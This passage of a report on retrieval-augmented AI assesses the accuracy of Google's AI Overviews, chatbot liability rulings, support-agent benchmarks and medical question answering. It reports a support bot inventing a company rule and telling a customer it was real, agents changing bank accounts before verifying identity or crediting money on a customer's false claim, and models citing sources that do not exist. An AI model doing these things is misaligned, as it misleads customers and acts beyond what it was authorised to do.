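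The 11.0% may still be too high, because the judge could use only text that the researchers had downloaded. They did not collect posts or videos from sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, which supply about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Correct temperatures in weather forecasts also looked unsupported, because the cited pages had changed by the time the software read them. In the climate category, which is mostly weather searches, only 48.2% of claims passed.

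All claims were supported in 41.9% of the overviews, and fewer than half were supported in 2.7%. An average overview contained about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 89% chance of being supported, only about 22% of overviews that long would be fully supported (0.89¹³). Short overviews explain part of the gap between 22% and 41.9%, but unsupported claims probably also cluster in particular answers. If so, users who ask the difficult questions that produce those answers face a much higher risk than average.

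Google says it holds back overviews on rapidly evolving topics, where stored knowledge is most likely to be out of date. Yet on 2 April, the day of the Artemis II launch, the share of searches with an overview rose to 32.1%. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of question-like searches, compared with 9.5% of other searches. People who type a full question may know less about the subject and so be less able to notice an error.

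### Why better sources are not enough

An obvious way to improve summaries is to draw on better pages, and Google appears to do this already. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, using combined ratings from experts and the public. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same page. The cited sites also scored higher under two of three alternative rating systems, with no significant difference under the third.

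Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on the first page of results, so Google doesn't select sources for overviews the same way it ranks pages. The citations from outside the first page had slightly higher credibility scores than the rest.

Even with these sources, 11.0% of claims lacked support. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources and the fidelity of the claims were largely independent. For example, the sites cited for sports scored slightly higher than those cited for health (0.748 versus 0.737), but 94.8% of health claims had support, while the rate for sports claims was close to the overall average of 89%.

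A credible source makes a faithful summary more likely to be true, but it doesn't make the summary faithful. In the Yo-Yo Ma case, Google had linked to the best possible source, the hall of fame itself, so a better source would not have helped. In the earlier formula for conflicts, better sources reduce w, the share of conflicts in which the passage is wrong, but don't raise f, the probability that the model follows the passage.

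The finding is limited because the credibility scores rate websites, not individual pages, and nobody swapped good sources for bad ones in an experiment. Xu and colleagues also checked whether the sources supported the answers, not whether the answers were true. Better sources would still reduce the errors that come from repeating a wrong page, so a search engine needs both good sources and a model that uses them faithfully.

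### Why the two rates are not comparable

Oumi found that 33% of claims lacked support, three times the rate in the other study. Most of the difference could come from how the researchers defined and measured support:

| | Webb | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Difficult factual questions | Trending US searches |
| Text used as evidence | Linked fragments | Full text of cited pages, without social media |
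| AI judge of support | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Claims per overview | About 3 | About 13 |
| Claims without support | 33% | 11.0% |
| Checked whether the answer was true | Yes | No |

The results therefore don't show that Google's overviews improved between February and April. The two figures for whole overviews, 39% and 41.9%, are close only by coincidence. The first counts only correct overviews whose claims, typically three, are all supported, while the second counts all fully supported overviews, whether or not they are true.

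Neither rate applies to a particular question, because the overviews keep changing. Xu and colleagues compared results for searches that appeared on more than one day. When Google showed an overview both times, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of cited pages in 0.24%. Oumi's results could change within seconds. A shop can test its refund answer and keep the page and model fixed, but a search engine that answers correctly today may use other pages tomorrow. A safety case for web search therefore needs continuous sampling, not just a test before launch.

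### Other search assistants

Other companies have this problem too. Pratik Verma, who runs a company that helps people use AI, told the New York Times that Google's technology was about as accurate as any of the leading systems. Xu and colleagues cite two studies of such systems. In 2024, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar audited ChatGPT's search feature and found that it confidently attributed material to the wrong source in most of the cases they tested. A 2025 evaluation of several models with web access found that between 50% and 90% of what the models wrote was not fully supported by the sources they cited.

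Both audits tested older systems. The August 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna described earlier are more current, but they used facts chosen to be difficult, so their results can't be used to rank OpenAI against Google.

### Who is responsible for checking

Few users follow the source links in AI summaries, although search companies often point out that they can. GoogleWatchBlog cites Pew Research Center research in which people opened a source link inside the summary on only 1% of result pages with an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those pages, compared with 15% of pages without a summary.

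Google still pointed to the links as a defence in a German court. On 20 January 2026, a search for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began by confirming the suspicion. The overview connected two related publishers with dubious companies, subscription traps and frequent name changes. A second search six days later gave a similar answer.

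On 28 May, the regional court in Munich prohibited Google from repeating most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). It found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies. The source listed first, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publishers.

The system had apparently taken accusations from an article about one company and applied them to another. This kind of error is difficult for an automatic checker to catch. The description of the billing practices had a basis in the law firm's article, so a program that compared only the wording might have approved it. To catch the error, the program would have had to check which company each accusation concerned.

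German law had previously protected search engines. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that an operator becomes liable for a linked page only after someone reports an obvious violation. The operator can't investigate every author, and without search engines the internet would be practically unusable. The Munich court gave several reasons why this protection doesn't extend to AI Overviews:

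- An overview arranges and evaluates information in its own words, and this one made claims that its sources did not contain. The court therefore treated it as Google's own statement.
- Google can check an overview without contacting anyone, at least by comparing it with the pages behind it.
- People can use the internet without overviews, because ordinary links already make the mass of information manageable.
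- The publishers would otherwise have had no effective remedy. They couldn't sue the owners of the source pages, who had never made the claims.

Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can compare the answer with its links. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The overview made sense on its own and gave readers no reason to doubt it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

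The court left open whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google must verify every overview before showing it. The court didn't need to decide this because the publishers had complained on 2 February, by email and through Google's online form. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address, and three weeks later asked by email for more information. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. The court also noted that Google had not shown that it had checked the claims in any way.

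By the time of the judgment, the disputed text no longer appeared, and newer overviews warned readers not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. Google said this removed the risk of repetition. The court disagreed because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would generate the claims again. A good answer today doesn't show that the system has stopped producing the bad one, which fits what Xu and colleagues observed about repeated searches.

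The judgment does not address how often overviews are wrong. It is also an interim injunction, so the parties only had to make their facts credible. The court rejected two of the publishers' requests, one about an alleged link to a debt collector that the publishers had not shown to be false, and one about a statement that appeared in neither overview.

Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google planned to appeal. The company said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how overviews work in general. The judgment was not yet final then, and no decision on an appeal seems to have been reported since.

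Other German courts have reached related conclusions. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview in question was not false, according to PPC Land. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) describes a Hamburg order from the same month that also attributes an overview directly to Google. Under that order, Google isn't liable for every error, but must act once the affected person has shown that a claim is false. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, expects the Federal Court of Justice to take up the question in an unfair competition case from Hamm.

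## Customer support assistants

A company that runs a support assistant writes the rules its customers ask about, so it can correct a wrong page itself, which Google can't do for the open web. It also has more at stake in each answer, because a customer may buy a ticket based on what the assistant wrote, and some assistants can change a booking or pay a refund without an employee seeing the request.

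The rule needed to answer a customer usually exists, but not always in a document that the assistant can search. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, checked 2,760 replies that human operators at the company T-Tech had sent to customers with questions about its referral programme, which pays a bonus for inviting friends. The documents and customer records available to an assistant fully supported only 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims in these replies. The other claims weren't necessarily wrong, because the operators could see records that the assistant could not. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark set in an invented online shop, only the operations lead knows a few of the support rules, and some company records contradict each other.

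### Air Canada's bereavement fares

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to a screenshot quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out requests after travel.

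Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee also pointed to the link and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust one part of a website more than another, or check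 one against the other. The Munich court later gave Google a similar answer about the links in its overviews. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision doesn't establish that the chatbot's reply was an AI hallucination, so the case is not evidence that RAG failed. Rivers noted that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the exchange took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee who wrote a faulty script, or forgot to update an old one, could have caused the same reply. Later accounts still often present the case as an AI hallucination. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for example, calls the chatbot's policy "fabricated".

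It does show that a link to the correct page may protect neither the customer nor the company. A program that compared the reply with the linked page could have caught the contradiction, whatever technology produced the reply.

The decision does not bind US courts, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says it does not bind courts in England and Wales either, but expects that an English court would reason in much the same way. Rivers relied on the ordinary duty to take reasonable care that statements to customers are accurate, and needed no new law about AI.

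### Cursor's invented login rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that switching devices logged them out. One wrote to the company and received an email from "Sam". According to eWeek, the email said that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that there was no such rule and that Sam was an AI bot. Some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

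Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, apologised and confirmed that an AI support bot had sent the incorrect reply. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes his later statement that the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue and now labelled AI replies to support emails. A bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections appears to have caused the logouts.

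In this case the company confirmed that an AI had made the mistake, but the published accounts don't show whether the bot searched any help pages before it answered. If it did, better search probably would not have found the true explanation, because the company was still investigating the bug. The bot should have handed the question to a person. A groundedness checker might also have stopped the email, since no help page could have supported the rule.

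Cursor has continued to use AI for support. Nolan reported in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (December 2025) that the company's own system handled 80% of its employees' support tickets. That figure doesn't cover customers' questions or show how many of the replies were right.

### Measuring whether agents follow a policy

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that measures how often support bots make mistakes. The model being tested is an agent, meaning it can use software tools, for instance to look up an order or cancel a flight. It receives the company's written policy, and a second language model plays a customer with a goal. The test mainly checks whether the agent leaves the company's database in the correct state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the benchmark as well suited to reliability tests, partly because explicit rules on refunds and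 change fees make violations measurable.

Researchers often report a score called pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all of k separate attempts. If every attempt succeeds with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, then

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So if eight customers make the same request, the chance that all eight get the right result is only 43%.

An agent that always succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 10 also has a success rate of 90%, but its pass^8 stays at 90%. A shop could make good use of this agent by sending those ten kinds of request to staff, which it couldn't do with an agent that fails at random. On Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a university leaderboard, two agents with accuracies of 83.1% and 78.5% scored 0.77 and 0.50 for the consistency of their outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

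Recent models do well when the software gives them the policy. In *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a corrected Japanese version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 completed 90.7% of airline tasks, 84.5% of retail tasks and 99.4% of telecom tasks. The open model GLM-5.2 was close behind. It failed 63 of 342 retail attempts, but an AI judge attributed only 23 of those failures, or about 7% of all attempts, to GLM-5.2. The judge attributed 36 to the simulated customer and 4 to the test itself.

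Older scores may be unreliable. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys. Yano and colleagues also found that the scoring software left out attempts in which a model repeatedly returned an empty reply or a malformed command. When they counted these as failures, the airline score of Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, fell from 93.3% to 28.7%.

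### When the agent has to find the policy

These tests put the whole policy in the prompt, so they leave out retrieval. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds retrieval with τ-Banking, which simulates customer support at a bank with 698 documents. A task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average. Some tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right page can't perform the action.

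The researchers gave the agents different access to the documents. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in a single attempt:

| What the agent received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No documents | about 2% (average of all models) |
| All 698 documents in the prompt | about 12% (best model) |
| A search tool | 25.5% (best model) |
| Only the documents that the task required | 39.7% (best model) |

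Retrieval clearly helped, and it worked better than putting everything in the prompt. But even when given exactly the right documents, the best model failed about 60% of the tasks. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to resolve the dispute first. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In another task, the customer falsely claims that the bank has approved all the disputes, and many agents credited the money without checking.

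Newer models have improved on these results. GPT-5.5 scores 37.4% in *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, which also sells support agents. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which tests models independently, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7%. According to The Code, Artificial Analysis replaced this test in its main index, so the newest models may be missing and the highest score could already be out of date.

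The tasks behind the 51% score are long, and one wrong change to an account fails the whole task. An agent with a 93% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, would complete only about half of its tasks if each took 9.5 steps. Most customers' questions need far fewer steps, so a score of 51% doesn't mean that an assistant gets half of all refund questions wrong.

The failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. With one of the search methods, GPT-5.2 completed 24.7% of tasks in a single attempt. If every task had the same chance of success, it would complete only 0.4% of them four times in a row (0.247⁴), but it completed 13.4% (13 of the 97 tasks). An operator can test repeatedly to look for tasks the model completes consistently and leave the rest to staff, although four successes are too few to show that a fifth attempt will work.

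### Results from a live support desk

T-Tech's referral assistant gives the most favourable evidence. The company trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, to search its documents and customer records and answer questions about bonuses. For eight days it assigned conversations at random to this agent or to its older procedural bot, with about 17,500 conversations in each group:

| | Older bot | New agent |
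|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers who wrote again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error in the advice | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The drop in repeat contacts suggests that more customers got help, which closed conversations alone don't prove. T-Tech had also decided in advance that critical errors could occur in at most 5% of the conversation segments that experts reviewed. The experts found such errors in 0.7% of 722 segments, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 1.6%. This result is close to the evidence that a safety case needs.

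The result covers one product at one company over a short period. The agent could only read records, and it sent operators the requests that required more authority. The result therefore doesn't show that a similar agent could safely pay refunds.

Better search would have improved the agent's answers very little. Stoianov and colleagues replaced the agent's search results with the correct passages in 207 conversations that depended on the documents. The share of answers that an AI judge flagged as unsupported or against the rules fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%. Training made a much larger difference. On 500 harder conversations, the judge flagged 68.6% of the original model's text answers and 8.6% of the trained agent's.

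During training, the model received a reward for each answer, built mainly around this formula:

R = p · (0.3 + 0.7c)

Here p measures how well the retrieved evidence supports the agent's claims, and c measures how many of the operator's verified points the answer covers. A fully supported answer that covers none of those points earns 0.3, while one that covers all of them but has support for only half of its claims earns 0.5. When the researchers rewarded coverage alone, the judge flagged 76.7% of the answers. The final agent's caution reduced the share of its responses that addressed what the customer wanted from 89.0% to 71.5%.

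### From quoting a rule to paying a refund

A support assistant can use a retrieved policy in four ways, each of which gives it more responsibility than the one before:

| What the assistant does | In the shop | What can still go wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the policy | Shows the section on refunds | The section is outdated or incomplete | Software that copies the text exactly |
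| Explains it | "You have 14 days from delivery" | The model drops or changes a condition | The model, with a check against the page |
| Applies it to a customer | "You can return the jacket until Friday" | The model uses the wrong date or order | A fixed rule that reads the account |
| Acts on it | Pays the refund | The shop loses money or denies a valid claim | A fixed rule, or an employee in unusual cases |

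According to the analysis on Mondaq, a chatbot can describe a policy correctly and still apply it wrongly to a particular customer. The shop's customer bought the jacket three weeks ago, but the 14 days start at delivery. If the jacket took ten days to arrive, the customer still has three days left. Even perfect retrieval from the help pages can't answer the question, because they contain neither the delivery date nor the customer's membership status.

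Ordinary software can settle it from the order record:

refund allowed if today − delivery date ≤ L, where L is 30 days for members and 14 for everyone else

The program also has to reject sale items. The model then has to interpret the request, find the right order and put the program's result into words. It can still choose the wrong order, so the assistant should show the customer the item and the amount before it pays. The shop should store the limit in one place and use it for both the program and the help page, or the two will eventually differ. A typing error in the stored limit would make both wrong, so a second employee should approve each change.

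### Where to put the fixed rule

Fixed rules help only if they control the right step. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on the τ-Banking tasks and counted how often an agent changed an account before verifying the customer's identity. One design gave the agent written procedures. Another used a program that led it through fixed phases, such as greeting, identity check and execution, and limited the tools it could use in each.

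The program with fixed phases lowered task success for four of the five models. Its identity check was also unreliable, because the agent could change the account without passing the check if the program misidentified the conversation's phase. Written instructions reduced unauthorised changes only for models that were already prone to making such changes.

The researchers then moved the same check into the tools that change accounts, so that they ran only if the system had recorded a successful identity check. Unauthorised changes fell to 0 of 467, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. This result is stronger evidence than a sample of model answers with no errors, because the code blocks the action whatever the model writes. The protection still depends on the identity check being sound.

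A shop can control refunds in the same way. The payment tool itself should verify the date and the order, and no instruction in the prompt should be able to override that check. Scripting the whole conversation makes less sense, because fixed procedures don't make a support system accurate by themselves. T-Tech's older procedural bot gave faulty advice more often than the agent that replaced it.

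### Requests for a person

Some decisions need judgement and should be left to staff, not a model or a formula. An employee has to inspect a returned jacket to see whether it has been worn, and a manager may want to make an exception for a bereaved customer. Staff should also handle problems that no document explains, like Cursor's logouts.

A chatbot can also do harm without giving a wrong answer. If a bank customer writes "That transfer was not mine", a polite reply doesn't help unless the message reaches the department that handles disputes. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, the bank must follow a set procedure once the customer gives qualifying notice, which can be oral. Regulation Z, which covers billing errors on credit accounts, generally requires written notice to a designated address within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. A customer who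 believes the chatbot has opened a dispute may miss that deadline. Scores for accuracy or supported claims don't capture this failure.

Regulators have identified these risks, but their guidance is general. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau listed inaccurate answers, failure to recognise disputes and poor access to staff as recurring problems with chatbots. The document created no new obligations. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned firms in its 2026 report about hallucinations and agents that act beyond what the user intended, according to PYMNTS.

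An operator can test the handover separately from the answers. Staff can write 300 different disputes, complaints and cancellations in the words customers would use, then count how many reach the right department. If all of them do, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for the share of missed messages.

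## Medical question answering

Few medical questions can be answered with a fixed rule, the way a shop can settle a refund from a delivery date and a formula. The right answer depends on the patient, and the evidence changes as regulators add warnings to drug labels and specialist societies revise their guidelines. A model's stored knowledge therefore soon becomes outdated. Clinicians also have to justify their decisions, so they want to know where advice comes from. Retrieval offers them current text and a source to check.

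A medical answer can do harm without containing a false statement. "Ibuprofen relieves this kind of pain" may be true, but a patient with severe kidney disease needs the warning that the answer left out. A groundedness checker would pass the answer, because the retrieved source supports everything in it. To find an omission, someone first has to write down what a complete answer must contain.

### Eighteen experts check every stage

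*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions, half from patients and half modelled on the US medical licensing exam. The reference answers contained 1,925 "must-have" statements, the facts that a correct answer needs. Each model answered every question twice, once from stored knowledge and once with 16 passages from medical articles, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements about the passages, the citations and the answers.

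The search did badly. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, meaning they at least partly supported one must-have statement. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages supported 33% of the must-have statements (40% for patients' questions and 26% for the exam questions, whose long case histories made searching harder).

The models then had to pick out the useful passages, about 3.5 per question. GPT-4o cited 1.8 of them on average, along with 2.6 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 41% and a recall of 49%. Llama's precision was 43% and its recall 27%. These figures count citations, and a model can use a passage without citing it. Both models also cited sources that were not among the passages. These outside sources made up 10% of GPT-4o's citations and 38% of Llama's, and the researchers could not find 77% of Llama's outside sources anywhere online.

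With retrieval, the share of answers without a factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. GPT-4o's drop was 12 answers out of 200, which could be due to chance, and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as an error. So the result is better evidence that this retrieval system didn't help than that it did harm.

The omissions are more revealing. The next table shows the share of must-have statements that the answers included, without and with retrieval:

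| Did the passages support the statement? | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and the model cited the passage | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Yes, but the model did not cite it | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| No | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

Retrieval made answers more complete when the model found and cited the right passage. When the passages lacked a fact, the models included it less often than they did without any documents. The last row matters most because it covers about two thirds of the must-have statements. Llama included many of these facts when it answered without documents, but left them out when it was given 16 passages about other things. Instructing the models to answer only from the passages would probably make such omissions more common.

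Some of the errors came from accurate documents that did not fit the question. When asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg, apparently because several of the retrieved studies used that as the standard single dose. GPT-4o had also correctly judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal, but with retrieval it called the level abnormal because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not apply to the patient. Nobody had tampered with these documents, unlike the altered drug doses in ClashEval and the planted exam answers in RAG-Stress, which models also adopted.

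Other mistakes are easier to spot. A search for whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama described her instead of the plant.

### What filtering and rewriting added

Kim and colleagues then tried two repairs. They trained a small model on the experts' judgements to filter out irrelevant passages. They also had the answering model write a provisional answer, which the software used as the search query. As measured by the filter, this second repair raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%.

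The researchers tested the repairs on five sets of multiple-choice questions. With both repairs, Llama's accuracy was up to 12.0 percentage points higher than without retrieval on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, and 8.2 points higher on the harder MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on these two sets and nothing on the other three, where it already scored well.

Ordinary retrieval accounts for 9.2 points of this 12-point gain. On MedMCQA, Llama scored 52.8% without retrieval, 62.0% with 32 unfiltered passages and 64.8% with 32 passages and both repairs. The repairs helped more on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, where 16 unfiltered passages lowered Llama's accuracy from 67.2% to 66.0% and the repairs raised it to 76.2%.

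The filter is unreliable. It kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant. A clinic that uses a filter like this should check whether it removes warnings and exceptions, because multiple-choice accuracy wouldn't show that.

### Newer models with the right guideline

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experts' work on the leading models of 2026. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026), the closest replication, was broader but tested models of about the same age. It combined five open models, ten question sets, four search methods and four document collections. Retrieval usually changed the results by no more than one or two points, and posts from the public forum Yahoo Answers helped about as much as medical textbooks.

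This could mean that the models made little use of the documents. But for open questions, the main score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so an answer with the wrong dose can still score well if the rest is similar. The scores also differ between studies. Without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B got 83.8% on the MedQA questions here and 67.2% in tests by Kim and colleagues, so the prompts or the scoring probably differed.

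Evidence on current models comes from a test that leaves out the search. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes between older and newer versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and the evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for the current recommendation. An AI judge decided whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and included every part of the revision that mattered:

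| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Even with the updated guideline in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models, gave a clinically wrong answer to about one question in 12. Common errors included dropping a condition, misstating how strongly the guideline recommends something, and applying advice to the wrong group of patients. For example, if a guideline newly recommends a drug for older adults except those with kidney disease, an answer that omits the exception is wrong for those patients, even though it looks up to date and cites the right document.

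Two clinicians checked 300 answers from the main part of the study, which used Qwen3-4B, and found that 144 did not fully include the guideline change. Of those, 61 were clinically wrong and 83 were incomplete but still compatible with the new guideline, so the 22% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that fell short are not all dangerous. The AI judge, GPT-5, was slightly more lenient than the clinicians about completeness.

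Instructing Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence reduced outdated content in its answers from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. It made no measurable difference to how often the answers included the whole change. The instruction addresses conflicts between old and new text, but a model that already follows the new text can still omit part of it.

The test was harder than ordinary use because every prompt also contained the outdated recommendation, but easier because a real system must first find the right guideline and work out which version applies to the patient.

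### Where retrieval helped

Other medical studies report clear gains. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 multiple-choice questions from a self-assessment programme for cardiologists. The questions are behind a paywall, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. All 14 models scored higher with retrieval from 123 guidelines and textbook documents, and the improvement was statistically significant for nine.

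Weak models gained most from retrieval. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose by 32.6 points to 57.5%, partly because retrieval corrected its bias toward answer A. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.6% to 86.0%. GPT-4o rose from 80.9% to 84.9% and DeepSeek R1, the top scorer, from 86.9% to 88.1%, but these last two gains could be due to chance.

GPT-4o did slightly better with retrieval in the study by Tarabanis and colleagues and slightly worse in the study by Kim and colleagues. A likely reason is that the two studies searched differently. Tarabanis and colleagues used a small collection chosen for the subject, and the models reworded each question before searching. Kim and colleagues searched more than 20 million articles, and their results improved once the model helped to write the query.

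Repeated searching can also help. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that can search in several rounds. It averaged 78.6% on four sets of medical questions, compared with 72.8% for the same model without retrieval, although each figure comes from a single run. In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025), retrieval raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a Swedish exam for doctors from 52.15% to 65.57%. The scoring counted badly formatted answers as wrong, so part of this gain may have come from better formatting.

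These results are good evidence that a well-chosen collection can supply facts that a model lacks. They can't show whether retrieval prevents omissions when a doctor asks an open question, because a multiple-choice test only requires the model to pick from the answers listed.

### Do the sources support the answer?

Clinicians are supposed to catch remaining errors by following the citations. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this can work, using a groundedness checker called SourceCheckup. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), SourceCheckup's verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

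The researchers used SourceCheckup to evaluate seven models on 800 medical questions, checking 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not fully support. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its statements still lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

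In the 2024 version, models without web access often invented links, and only 40% to 70% of their web addresses were valid. Search removed this problem, but models still cited real pages that didn't support the sentences they were cited for, which is harder to notice.

The models are now old, and the rates have probably improved. When Xu and colleagues checked Google's summaries in spring 2026, the cited pages supported 94.8% of the health claims. The two studies used different questions and judges, so the difference doesn't measure progress exactly.

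*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, argues that readers have to ask whether a source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is good enough for what they intend to do. The Advil answer fails the last of these tests because the study, though real and involving volunteers who took 400 mg, was not designed to find the safest dose.

### Tools that clinicians already use

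Retrieval systems are rarely tested in clinics. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval in health care and found that only 17 had tested a system prospectively, in clinical workflow or actual use. Forty-one checked whether the answers were based on the retrieved evidence, and 45 included a formal safety evaluation.

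OpenEvidence, the search tool for doctors, has attracted the most outside attention. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations in the tool's answers to 150 prompts. They confirmed no fabricated references and found three attribution errors, but they did not test whether the references supported the answers.

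A review of 11 early studies, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, found that OpenEvidence performed best on questions with clear guidelines and less consistently on complex cases. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries, who also wrote the paper, rated its answers on ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but the score for comprehensiveness was 73%, which again suggests omissions.

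Two larger comparisons in 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Researchers at NYU Langone Health published the first in Nature Medicine in June, after releasing a preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). According to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), the published version compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better than the clinical tools on two public benchmarks and on 100 questions based on real queries from doctors, for which 12 blinded physicians rated the answers. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), the clinical tools did about as well on the real queries as Google's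 AI Overviews.

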